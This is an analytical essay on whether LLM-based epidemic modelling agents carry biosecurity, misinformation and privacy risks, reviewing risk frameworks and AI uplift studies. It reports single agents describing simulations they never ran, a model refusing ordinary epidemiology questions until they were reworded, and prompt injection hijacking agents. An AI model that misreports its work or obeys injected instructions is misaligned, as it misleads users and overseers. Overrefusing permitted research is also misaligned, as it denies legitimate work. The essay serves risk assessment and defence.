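The index has eight categories: viral vector design; protein engineering; small biomolecule design; genetic modification and genome design; pathogen property prediction; host–pathogen interaction prediction; immune system modelling and vaccine design; and experimental design, simulation and automation. None of them is population-level epidemic modelling.

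Two of the category names might mislead a hurried reviewer. "Simulation" in the last category refers to planning and automating experiments and production, not simulating outbreaks. "Pathogen property prediction" is for tools that identify biological features, such as those affecting virulence or the species a pathogen can infect. It looks like a more plausible match because EPIAGENT estimates a transmission rate when it fits a simulator to past cases, but that rate reflects both the organism's properties and the behaviour of the people it infects, and it describes an outbreak that has already happened.

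A modelling agent's absence from the index therefore doesn't show that it needs no action. Researchers reached that conclusion about 29 tools after examining each one. About half of the assessed tools needed no action, but a developer can't infer from this that an unlisted tool probably needs none either. The 57 assessed tools are not a random sample, and a percentage for protein-design software and similar tools doesn't apply to a different kind of program.

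The index also addresses only some kinds of harm. Zakaria says the main risk from these tools is that they speed up the development of new biological capabilities, and contrasts this with misinformation and persuasion. Even if the researchers had assessed EpidemIQs, a low score would not have addressed Samaei and colleagues' worry about misleading forecasts. Zakaria also acknowledges that "rigid classification schemes fail to capture edge cases".

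RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor now under way, a continuously updated platform that will track new tools and provide public summaries, with more detailed assessments for trusted government users. RAND also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and the developer's plans for releasing it. This could help a team without biosecurity expertise, though RAND cautions that the calculator will not certify that a model is safe. If the calculator keeps the present eight categories, the developer of a modelling agent may not find one that fits.

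### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's access tiers

The index rates tools but does not cover who should be able to use them. Carter and Butchello (2026) address this question in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They propose four risk levels, each with rules on access. The rules are looser when the developer hosts the tool and people use it through an online interface, because the developer can then monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

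| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

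At level 2, the developer may only need to confirm a user's email address and institution. By level 4, the developer would also look at project plans and perhaps funding documents.

A reviewer placing a modelling agent in this scheme first has to decide whether it counts as a biological AI tool. Carter and Butchello define such a tool as one that its developers trained on biological data and whose purpose is to predict, explain or design something biological. An epidemic projection arguably predicts something biological. The training condition is harder to meet, because the backbone model learned from general text and the simulator is fitted to counts of infections and deaths. The framework is clearly about things like genomes and proteins, so a plain modelling agent probably falls outside the definition, although someone could call those counts biological data.

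If the reviewer applies the framework anyway, a plain modelling agent would land in level 1. Carter and Butchello list possible misuse scenarios for the same eight categories as the RAND index, and the agent matches none of them. They also give three factors that might raise a tool's level: new experimental data, the ability to produce novel designs, and generalisability. The first two clearly do not apply. Generalisability does not apply either, even though the agent can handle almost any infectious disease, because the factor concerns designs or predictions across many organisms or their parts, and an SEIR model contains no information about the organism or its parts.

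The framework's example of a level 1 tool supports this placement, because that tool, a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules, contains much more biology than any epidemic model. However, the framework mainly covers the risk that someone might use a tool to design pathogens. A developer can fairly say that a modelling agent would rank very low on that scale, but would need another scale for misuse that doesn't involve designing them.

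A tool's level matters because full open release is appropriate only at level 1. EpidemIQs and the Epydemix framework are already open source, which amounts to treating them as level 1. If a later assessment put either tool at a higher level, new access rules would apply only to future versions, because developers cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

### Industry guidance and company rules

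In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief on AI agents that operate biological tools. It concentrates on tools that materially contribute to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning, or to making further tools for such work. Many defensive or analytic tools, such as those for benign classification, interpretation and quality control, "are not the primary focus".

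The Forum does not say explicitly whether epidemic modelling is among the tools it set aside. It seems to fit, because it is always analytic and often defensive, but the Forum wrote "many" such tools, not all, and forecasting is not among its examples. The Forum was also choosing a subject for one brief, which is mainly about risks that arise when agents and biological tools work together. A developer who cites the passage can say that the industry is focused on other tools, but the Forum did not find that the tools it left out are safe.

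Companies that supply backbone models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid customers to use them to develop biological weapons, but an epidemiologist can't tell from such a ban whether a model will answer ordinary modelling questions. Samaei and colleagues had to reword most of their academic questions before o3 answered them. A reviewer should therefore check whether the supplier's current rules explicitly permit epidemiology, and separately whether its filters allow such work. The answers can change whenever the company revises its policy or the user switches to another backbone model. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no supplier able to enforce any rules.

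Even if a company's usage rules explicitly permitted epidemiology, that would be limited evidence that these tools are low-risk. Usage rules govern what customers may ask of a general-purpose model, and a company could reasonably permit epidemiology because the benefits outweigh a known risk.

### Results for a plain modelling agent

| Framework | Test applied | Treatment of epidemic modelling | Result |
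|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of May 2024 (replaced) | Does an experiment enhance a pathogen? Voluntary advice covered some software | No mention in the definition of Category 2 pathogens | Outside Category 2; a broad reading of the voluntary advice would include it |
| US policy of July 2026 (in force) | Does research with a biological agent risk a listed outcome and serious consequences? | No mention, though a general clause covers computational models | Not prohibited unless an entity of concern is involved |
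| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Is it laboratory research with biohazards? | No mention in the proposed scope | Outside |
| Pannu and colleagues | Does the model have a capability of concern? | Included if based on pathogen genomic data | Outside the listed capability, but the list is not exhaustive |
| RAND Europe index | How misuse-relevant, mature and available is the tool? | Not among the eight categories | Not assessed |
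| Nuclear Threat Initiative tiers | Could the tool contribute to a listed misuse scenario? | Not among the eight categories | Probably outside; level 1 if a reviewer applies the tiers anyway |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Does the tool materially contribute to biological design or experimental planning? | No mention | Probably outside the main focus; no risk rating |
| Backbone supplier's usage rules | Does the company prohibit or filter the request? | Check the current rules for each model | Depends on the supplier; filters may block legitimate work |

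## When the tool is joined to general-purpose AI or genetic data

EPIAGENT's impact statement covers only the framework that Datta and colleagues built. Anyone who runs EPIAGENT also relies on three OpenAI models, which contain a great deal of knowledge beyond epidemiology. The claim that "our framework does not generate or design pathogens" can therefore be true yet leave out much of what the user receives.

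This objection is easy to overstate, because a framework may add nothing dangerous to a language model its users already have. The objection is stronger when an agent can search the web and run any code it writes, and stronger still when the agent can operate biological AI tools or predict a pathogen's properties from genetic data.

### The model underneath

A developer who builds on GPT-4.1 did not train it or choose its safeguards. If a user asks for laboratory guidance, Datta and colleagues control only whether the framework passes the question to the model. The answer also depends on what the model learned in training and what OpenAI blocks.

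Safeguards can differ even between two models from the same supplier. When Samaei and colleagues tried single-agent runs on o3, OpenAI's usage policy stopped most of them, but every EpidemIQs run on GPT-4.1 finished. A reader could not have predicted from a description of EpidemIQs alone which requests would get through.

A developer might try to fill this gap by citing the supplier's own safety tests. That was difficult for GPT-4.1 because, as AllSides (2025) reported, OpenAI launched it without a system card, the document in which the company normally publishes such tests, and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. This is mildly reassuring, since a model behind the frontier is less likely to have alarming abilities, but it is not a test result. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* records the company's decision that those two models fell below its "High" threshold for biological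 and chemical capability, but the decision doesn't cover GPT-4.1 or o3-mini, the reasoning model inside EpidemIQs.

Suppliers also replace their models quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks before the date on the EPIAGENT preprint. Software developers kept their access at that point, so EPIAGENT could still use them. But OpenAI warns developers that software built on its models "may need occasional updates to keep working", and a model stops accepting standard requests once OpenAI shuts it down. Anyone who wants to run EPIAGENT for years will have to move it to newer models.

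Replacing the underlying model can change both what the system can do and what it refuses to do. RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, note that strong results on biology tests have led to stricter protections for certain models. EPIAGENT's impact statement would stay the same if a user replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI treats as "High" in biological and chemical risk, even though the new system might have more knowledge of laboratory work and refuse more questions about it.

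### What the wrapper adds

A developer can concede all of this and still defend the low-risk claim. Most people who can use EPIAGENT can also use its language models directly, so they don't need EPIAGENT to get whatever laboratory help those models give. On this view, a developer is responsible only for the marginal uplift of the wrapper (the software built around somebody else's model). A tester could measure that uplift by giving people the model with and without the wrapper, then subtracting the success rate without it from the success rate with it.

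For epidemic modelling, the EpidemIQs experiments come close to such a test, with a gap of 57 percentage points between the full system and a single agent on GPT-4.1. Nobody has measured the difference for laboratory guidance, but it is probably zero or even negative, because the wrapper contains nothing designed for that purpose and its fixed procedure gets in the way of unrelated requests.

A wrapper can also be useful without adding much ability. Agents reached the same broad conclusions about vaccination in Italy with and without the Epydemix framework, but their costs were more predictable with it. Gozzi and colleagues report that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the cost of carrying out the plan was 0.15 with the framework and 0.35 without it. Given the average costs, the typical spread was about 23 cents a run with the framework and 75 cents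 without it. These figures are rough because each group had only four runs. A health agency would value the consistency, which seems unlikely to add much risk on its own.

The marginal argument is a good one, but it supports a narrower claim than the one Datta and colleagues made. It supports the claim that EPIAGENT adds no laboratory guidance to what its language models already offer. Their statement, "Our framework does not provide laboratory guidance," sounds like a description of everything the user gets. A health official who read only that statement might wrongly conclude that nothing in the installation could discuss laboratory work.

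The comparison also assumes that users could use the same model on the same terms without the tool. It fails if the developer has special access that users would not otherwise get. It also fails if the developer has trained the model further, because the supplier's safety tests were done on the model before that training.

A developer has to make the marginal argument separately for each kind of help. EpidemIQs may add nothing to a user's laboratory skills while raising their success at modelling by 57 points. The developer therefore can't use the marginal argument to answer concerns about the modelling itself, such as misleading forecasts.

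### Which designs make the claim checkable

A reader can check the claim that a tool "does not design pathogens" much more easily if the tool's abilities are few enough to list in full.

The Epydemix framework has such a list in its configuration files, which offer four simple compartmental base models, like SEIR, and optional modules for vaccination, fading immunity and clinical outcomes such as hospital stays. The register classifies every parameter as a rate, probability, count, duration, proportion or dimensionless number. A genetic sequence is none of these, so a reviewer could establish in an afternoon that the list has no place to enter one.

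But the agent can go outside the menu by calling the library directly or using other software on the computer. Gozzi and colleagues could therefore make a very firm statement about the menu but only a weak one about the agent. To extend the firm statement to the whole tool, they would have to block the agent from using any other commands, which would also remove much of the flexibility researchers want.

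EPIAGENT's curated library of textbooks gives less assurance than it seems to, because it limits only what the developers supply and does not restrict what the language model can discuss. A developer can publish the titles, and a reader can check that they are all about epidemiology, but retrieval only adds passages to what the model learned in training. The agent could still draw simpler flow graphs without the textbooks. EPIAGENT's template is a better boundary because the code has to return projected series, such as infections and deaths, regardless of what the model has learned.

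EpidemIQs can search the open web and run any code it writes, so a reader cannot list everything it could do. The developers can truthfully say that they built no component for laboratory guidance, but testing is needed to find out whether the system would find such guidance and pass it on.

Once such a system is running, records of its use can help a developer find out what happened, but they don't justify a promise made before release. The Frontier Model Forum advises monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because warning signs may be spread across tool calls, code execution and data access instead of appearing in one exchange.

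A newer design constrains the language model more tightly. In *EpiWorld* (2026), a language model proposes public-health policies using a library of protocol constraints, surveillance tools and lessons from earlier decisions. An epidemic model then simulates each proposal's possible effects, and an expert must approve the recommendation. This is a sensible way to catch bad policies, but it gives limited support to a low-risk claim. The library gains lessons with experience, so a review at release does not cover those added later. The expert's approval of a policy is also not a check on what else the language model can do.

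So the low-risk claim is easiest to check when a tool has a fixed menu that the software enforces. A flexible tool isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developers need to support the claim with test results instead of pointing to a menu.

### Agents that operate biological AI tools

The marginal argument assumes that the contributions of the model and the wrapper can be added up. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this assumption can fail when an AI agent operates biological AI tools, because the combination may have capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation".

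The Forum worries that agents could reduce the expertise needed to use biological AI tools. These tools are often hard to use because a person has to know which one suits a task, prepare the data, run the software and interpret the output. An agent that could do these things would make existing abilities available to more people without any advance in the biology. Testing the tool alone would miss this if the testers were experts, and testing the language model alone would miss it if the model had no tools to operate. The Forum also worries that agents could help experts do more than they can now.

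Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a forecasting job at a health agency has four independent steps and an analyst gets each one right 60% of the time. The whole job succeeds 0.6⁴ of the time, or about 13%. If an agent raises each step to 90%, the whole job succeeds 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. Testing one step at a time would show a 1.5-fold improvement, while the whole job improves about fivefold. EpidemIQs is a real and harmless example of the same effect. Anyone who had tested GPT-4.1 alone on the five epidemic questions would have badly underestimated the system built around it.

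Lee and colleagues assessed seven language-model agents on the early stages of selecting and operating biological AI tools. The agents could manage many of these first steps, which might lower the expertise a malicious user needs. Their reliability was mixed, and the closed-weight models, which outsiders can use but not download, frequently refused or ran into content filters. The researchers recommend more targeted testing of the agents' design abilities.

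This finding covers only the first steps of a project, so it doesn't show that an agent can take a novice through a whole one. The refusals also make it harder to interpret, because a refusal shows that a model's safeguards worked on that occasion but not whether the model could have done the task. Because the assessment came out in June 2026, it doesn't cover models released since then.

None of EPIAGENT, EpidemIQs and the Epydemix framework comes with a biological AI tool. The coding agent that operates Epydemix might be able to run one if the user had installed it, but the same agent could do so without Epydemix, so the marginal argument still holds for Gozzi and colleagues. It would not hold for a developer who connected an epidemic modelling tool to a biological AI tool and offered the connection as a feature. That developer would have created the combination and would need to test it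 as a whole.

The Forum similarly reports that protections inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough on their own, and recommends coordinating safeguards across the model, the agent software, the tools and the infrastructure. For higher-risk work it suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review. It also says that biological tools differ in risk, so knowing that a system has one attached is not enough to judge how dangerous the system is.

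### Where genetic data changes the answer

The best reason to think an epidemic model reveals little about a pathogen is that someone has to enter the pathogen's properties, such as transmissibility and immune escape (a variant's ability to infect people who would otherwise have been immune). Adding genetic data weakens this reason only if the system outputs those properties instead of taking them as inputs.

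| System | What it receives about a variant | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EPIAGENT | A low or high assumption about immune escape | Projected infections and deaths |
| PandemicLLM | Written summaries of known traits, and the variant's recent share of sequenced cases | One of five hospitalisation trends |
| A sequence-based predictor | Genetic or protein sequence | Predicted biological properties |

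In EPIAGENT's booster scenarios, immune escape is an assumption that people chose. The earlier worked example had an R0 of 2.5 and a population 60% immune, so each case led to one new case. If a new variant evaded a fifth of that immunity, the immune share would fall to 48%, each case would lead to 0.52 × 2.5, or 1.3, new cases, and the outbreak would grow. The calculation assumes the figure of a fifth and doesn't show which genetic change, if any, would have that effect.

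Du, Zhao and colleagues built PandemicLLM by further training Llama 2, a publicly available language model from Meta. They described it in a 2024 preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, and in a 2025 journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*. For each US state and week, the system receives a description of about 300 words covering the population, health system, current policies, vaccination, recent hospital admissions and real data about the variants in circulation. It predicts whether hospitalisations will fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially over the next one or three weeks. The preprint reports tests over 16 weeks, while Welsh, in *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*, gives 19 months for the published work.

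The description of a variant summarises authoritative reports on its infectiousness, severity and resistance to immunity, and gives the trend in its share of cases. Scientists elsewhere have already sequenced the samples and studied the variant, and PandemicLLM receives their conclusions as text. Du and colleagues found that this information improved the forecasts without retraining, which is useful when a new variant appears in the middle of an outbreak. Such data is plentiful. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* describes how laboratories worldwide shared genomes of the COVID-19 virus in close to real time.

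EPIAGENT's two exclusions would also be true of PandemicLLM, and the reasoning behind them still holds because PandemicLLM takes the variant's traits as inputs. The published lists are less clear about PandemicLLM. Pannu and colleagues' entry on epidemic modelling covers models based on pathogen genomic data, and PandemicLLM uses genomic surveillance data, so a literal reading could include it. A narrower reading that excludes it makes more sense, because PandemicLLM learns from official reports that a variant is spreading quickly and does not predict this from the genome.

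Sequence-based predictors do try to predict biological properties. Harvard Gazette's *forecasting the next variant* (2025) describes research that combined a biophysical model with AI to identify high-risk variants of the COVID-19 virus from changes in one of its proteins. The research was meant to provide early warning, since laboratories can't test every possible mutation at the start of a pandemic.

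When the software predicts a variant's properties, it is still not designing a variant or giving instructions for laboratory work, so a developer could accurately repeat EPIAGENT's low-risk claim. But the claim is no longer reassuring, because the system now produces biological knowledge that its user did not have to supply. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that models of this kind can increasingly predict results that once required laboratory experiments.

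Reviewers assess a sequence-based predictor as a biological AI tool, even if its main users are epidemiologists. Hanke and colleagues define biological AI models as those trained on substantial quantities of "non-natural-language biological data" such as sequences or structures. A model trained on viral sequences to predict immune escape meets this definition, and RAND Europe's index also has a category for predicting pathogen properties. PandemicLLM probably does not meet the definition, because its developers turned the information about variants into sentences before training.

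Hanke and colleagues propose that some of these models should go through a review of risks and benefits before anyone trains them. The review would apply if developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Data would count as sensitive if it ranked above the lowest level on a proposed five-level scale. The review would be voluntary at first. They expect it to apply to only a small fraction of models, since most biological AI models pose no substantial risk.

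Their case for acting so early is that developers often build these models for one purpose and know it from the start, whereas general-purpose models can develop worrying abilities that nobody intended. An early review suits a team that sets out to predict immune escape, because it can't plausibly be surprised when its model does so. A team that builds an epidemic simulator on GPT-4.1 has no comparable way of knowing everything the underlying model can do, so it needs to test the finished system.

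A developer could also combine a sequence-based predictor, which estimates a variant's transmissibility, with an epidemic model that turns the estimate into a projection. Health agencies would have good uses for this during an outbreak. The combined system would match Pannu and colleagues' entry however it is read, although the epidemic model alone would not. Its developers should have it reviewed as a biological AI tool, even if they took the epidemic model unchanged from a system like EPIAGENT.

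## Misuse that needs neither a new pathogen nor a laboratory

The low-risk claim is strongest for a modelling agent with no genetic data and no connection to biological AI tools. Someone might still use such an agent to help plan an attack, mislead people about an epidemic, or learn things about the people whose data it holds. None of these uses requires the tool to design a pathogen or guide laboratory work, so the risks could remain even if both of EPIAGENT's exclusions are true.

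### A 2005 dispute over a mathematical model

In 2005, the US health department objected to the publication of a mathematical model of what could happen if someone deliberately contaminated part of the food supply. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a Stanford graduate student, had developed the model. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had accepted their paper and planned to publish it in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, called the paper a "road map for terrorists", and the journal delayed publication while Academy and government officials met.

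The delay lasted four weeks, according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. PNAS then published the paper "as originally accepted", with an editorial by Bruce Alberts, the president of the Academy. Alberts thought a terrorist would learn nothing important from the paper that was not already on the web, according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. He also argued that publishing such analysis openly can make the country safer, according to Check (2005) in *Bioterror paper gets online*. Wein added that open publication helps the public put pressure on slow policymakers.

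The department did not change its mind. A spokesman told CBS News that it respected the Academy's position but disagreed with it, and that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any consequences.

Wein had discussed the work with federal officials the previous autumn. He later sent the paper to a department official who had asked for it, heard nothing back, and assumed there was no problem. PNAS had also carried out the security review that it and other journals had promised in 2003. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the dispute showed this promise was not enough and that journals needed "real guidelines".

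Simonson's objection was about planning, and he did not claim that the paper taught anyone to make anything. The department therefore treated a mathematical model as a security risk even though it involved no pathogen design or laboratory guidance. Alberts replied with an argument about uplift, comparing the paper with what people could already find online, but neither man had a measurement to settle the matter.

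The dispute is a poor guide to how risky epidemic models are, because Wein and Liu modelled contamination that does not spread from person to person, so their model has no R0 and no epidemic curve. Simonson also objected to the amount of detail about one particular system, and a general SEIR model contains no such detail. But a modelling agent is harder to oversee than a paper in one respect. PNAS could pause a single article and ask for advice, whereas the developer of an open-source agent never sees most of what its users produce.

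### Studies of attack planning

Researchers have since tried to measure whether AI helps people plan attacks. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) describes an early study in which teams of experts played malicious non-state actors, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* notes that there were 15 teams and that the viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64).

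Walsh (2024) points to a team that joined partway through, whose members were very experienced with language models. It scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams, which suggests that a team's make-up mattered more than access to AI. A study of only 15 teams that differ this much could easily miss a modest effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

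*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant, in an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed. They cite a more recent study in which models without the relevant safeguards substantially helped people with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. They caution that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and soon became outdated.

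*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a much larger study that researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published in July 2026, found material uplift for radiological threats but not for the other three kinds it tested, including biological threats. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. A real but smaller gain would not have counted. The scores were also expert judgements of plans that nobody carried out.

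In the study, separate panels scored the scientific and operational sides of each plan, and their scores often differed. For chemical threats, the model gave no scientific uplift, but its operational help with revising plans came close to the threshold. This suggests that an AI system could give an attacker some practical help even if it gives no scientific help.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also treats operational help as a separate condition. In one scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce a pathogen of a certain complexity rises by 10 percentage points, and AI also enables them to design worrying operational plans. The estimated chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1% a year. Outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar median estimates, but with great uncertainty.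 Because both conditions change at once, the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of operational help. But a developer who rules out laboratory guidance has addressed only the first condition.

These studies are about general-purpose language models, which can discuss every part of a plan, so they don't show whether a tool that projects hospital occupancy would add anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between describing a biological threat and producing one, especially for people without relevant expertise. According to Chan and colleagues, a person working alone would still struggle with the physical work, while an organised group could pool its members' skills and make more use of the same information. They recommend measuring planning and physical execution separately. Nobody has published such a measurement for a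 modelling agent.

### How the same models support preparedness

A developer can reply that governments need these models to prepare for the events that worry biosecurity experts. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference brought together 14 senior leaders and experts to work through a fictional pandemic that began with a deliberate release. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exercise's numbers came from a compartmental model similar to the SEIR model, with extra states for people who were on ventilators, vaccinated or dead.

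The model treated each of WHO's six regions separately, which matters because their hospitals differ so much. Estimated ventilators per 100,000 people ranged from 2.4 in South-East Asia to 21.5 in the Americas, a difference that a single global average would have hidden. In the story, ventilator shortages became severe in low-resource settings.

The appendix gives a source for each assumption. The R0 and the effect of measures such as masks and social distancing come from data on past outbreaks, while the start date for vaccination comes from the story. Readers can tell which parts of the projection rest on evidence and which the writers chose.

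The exercise shows that modelling is useful for defence, but it does not rule out other uses. Still, this reply is better than a general appeal to the benefits of public health. If a projection leads a government to buy ventilators or prepare a vaccine, those measures reduce the damage from an outbreak whatever its cause. One participant in the exercise suggested that AI would strengthen governments' defences in particular, partly through better modelling of outbreaks.

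This reply seems adequate for now for a plain modelling agent, since such agents have a real defensive use and nobody has shown that they give an attacker meaningful help. A developer would need a better answer for a tool that held detailed information about a real system, which Simonson objected to in 2005.

### How a forecast can mislead

Someone can produce a misleading forecast with a model that works perfectly, just by choosing its inputs. In the earlier example, a city of one million faced an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5, and 0.8% of infected people needed a hospital bed for 10 days. Bed-days (one person in a bed for one day) are the population times the share infected, times the share of infected people who need a bed, times the length of stay in days. The table compares the estimate from that example with two others.

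| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Share of people infected | 79.7% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| Share of infected people who need a bed | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Length of stay | 8 days | 10 days | 12 days |
| Bed-days | 38,000 | 71,000 | 113,000 |

Early in an outbreak, when data are scarce, an expert might accept any number in the first, third or fourth row, but the highest total is nearly three times the lowest. An official who wanted to close a ward could publish only the low column, and a hospital lobbying for money could publish only the high one. Either could share the code, and anyone who ran it would get the published answer.

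Readers are most likely to check R0, but it makes the least difference here. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 reduces infections by only about 11%. Lowering the share of people who need a bed reduces the total demand for beds by 25%, and shortening the length of stay reduces it by 20%. A reviewer who checked only R0 would miss most of the slant.

The checks built into modelling agents would not catch the slant either, because every state still has a sensible number of people and every setting is within its permitted range. Seeing the other columns exposes it. This is one advantage of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, where no group can choose its own assumptions to suit a conclusion.

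An agent's assumptions can also vary from run to run, which gives a dishonest user another way to slant the result. In the Italian exercise, where the agent chose the vaccination rates itself, peak hospital occupancy under rapid rollout varied about fortyfold between runs. A campaigner could rerun the same prompt and publish an accurate report of the most convenient run without mentioning the others. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of giving the result they wanted, 20 runs would have about an 88% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.9^20) and would cost around $31 at EpidemIQs' prices.

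### Deception and honest error

An honest mistake can look as respectable as a slanted forecast. Severance and colleagues assumed the world could give 4 million vaccine doses a day, and described this as close to the peak during the COVID-19 pandemic. But countries gave roughly nine billion doses in 2021, or about 25 million a day on average, so the assumed rate looks much too low. Reaching all 7.9 billion people in the model with a single-dose vaccine would take more than five years at the assumed rate, but about ten months at 25 million doses a day.

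The low rate hardly affected the exercise because the scenario ended as vaccination began. But a planner who copied the rate into another model would get a badly wrong answer about recovery and could cite a published source for it.

Deception differs from error in intent, which readers usually can't see in a model's output, and the two need different remedies. Better validation, review by a colleague and a clear list of assumptions help modellers avoid honest mistakes. Someone who wants to deceive will pass the validation, leave out the inconvenient runs and describe the assumptions as standard. To catch this, an independent group has to run the model with other assumptions, or a rule has to make modellers register their scenarios in advance.

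There is good evidence that these tools make errors. EPIAGENT can fit past data well with the wrong model, and in the EpidemIQs experiments, single agents sometimes described simulations they had never run. A user could pass on a report containing such errors in good faith. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to trust confident-sounding AI output uncritically, and equations, plots and references make a manuscript sound very confident.

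Evidence of deliberate deception with these tools is much weaker. Samaei and colleagues warn of plausible-looking misinformation, but the papers on EPIAGENT, EpidemIQs and the Epydemix framework report no cases of it. The worry rests partly on persuasion experiments, in which AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content, according to Bengio and colleagues. These results make deception with a modelling agent plausible, but don't show how often it happens.

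People could already cherry-pick assumptions with a spreadsheet, or invent a number, without an AI agent. The agent adds supporting material, such as working code and a methods section, that used to suggest somebody had done careful work. A developer could reply that the same agent helps critics, who can rerun a suspicious forecast with different assumptions in minutes. This is a good answer if the code is public and somebody has time to run it, but it is less helpful when there are too many studies to check.

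### Mass-produced studies

Reviewers outside epidemiology already face this pressure. In October 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), describes the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

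These totals cover every subject on arXiv and include papers that people wrote themselves, so they don't show how many epidemic studies AI produced. They also don't show how many of those studies were wrong, since a thin paper can be correct. They do show that the operators of a large scientific server considered the volume serious enough to limit submissions.

arXiv's cap on submissions also does little about misleading epidemic forecasts. One person can still post 24 papers a year, and EpidemIQs can write a month's allowance of two in about 40 minutes. A group can submit under several names, and the cap doesn't apply to other servers or to a report sent directly to a minister. It also restricts true and false papers alike. Its main benefit is that moderators have more time for each submission.

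A large number of studies can also mislead because people reasonably treat agreement between studies as evidence. Suppose three studies each have a 21% chance of being wrong, which was EpidemIQs' failure rate in its tests. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is less than 1% (0.21³ ≈ 0.009). But if all three inherit the same mistake from the same language model, that chance is still 21%, and the second and third studies add no evidence.

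Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, though they say evidence from systems in real use is limited. EPIAGENT and EpidemIQs both used GPT-4.1 in their published tests. An agency that ran both and got the same answer should therefore be less reassured than if two teams of human modellers had agreed.

Using AI to review the extra papers may not work well. GPT-4o judged EpidemIQs' reports more generously than the human reviewers did, and it could not check the simulations behind them. An AI reviewer that could open and run the code might do better, particularly if it used a different backbone model from the agent that wrote the paper.

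### Privacy

The published modelling agents use little or no personal data. EPIAGENT receives weekly totals, the Epydemix framework uses averages for each age group, and the people in EpidemIQs' contact networks are simulated. Privacy becomes a serious concern when a health agency supplies an agent with patient records, phone locations or lists of who met whom. The agency may have good reason to, since detailed data can make a model more realistic.

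Removing names is often not enough to hide who the data describe. Suppose that a town of 100,000 people has 100 new cases in a week and publishes them in a table by sex, district and five-year age band. With 2 sexes, 20 districts and 16 age bands, the table has 640 cells, or about 0.156 cases per cell. If the cases are spread at random, the share of non-empty cells that contain exactly one case is:

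λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ))

Here λ is the average number of cases per cell. About 92% of the entries in the table therefore describe a single patient. Each cell covers about 156 residents, so the table alone doesn't identify the patient. But a neighbour who noticed that a man in his seventies was away that week might work out who the patient is. Recovering someone's identity from data without names is called re-identification.

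Using larger groups lowers the share a lot. With 5 districts and 4 age bands, the table has 40 cells and the share is about 22%. A model that uses only four age groups doesn't need finer age data, though it may lose useful detail about districts.

Location data are harder to protect. A phone that spends most nights at one address and most working days at another points to its owner even without a name, since few people share both addresses. Contact data also raise a problem of consent, because a patient who lists everybody they met last week will name people who never agreed to take part.

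An AI agent also creates new ways for data to leak. Bengio and colleagues list documented failures, including an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. They also describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database to make an agent act against its user's wishes. An agent that both reads patient records and searches the open web would be an obvious target. Even without an attack, an agency whose agent runs on a hosted model sends the model's supplier any records the agent includes in its requests.

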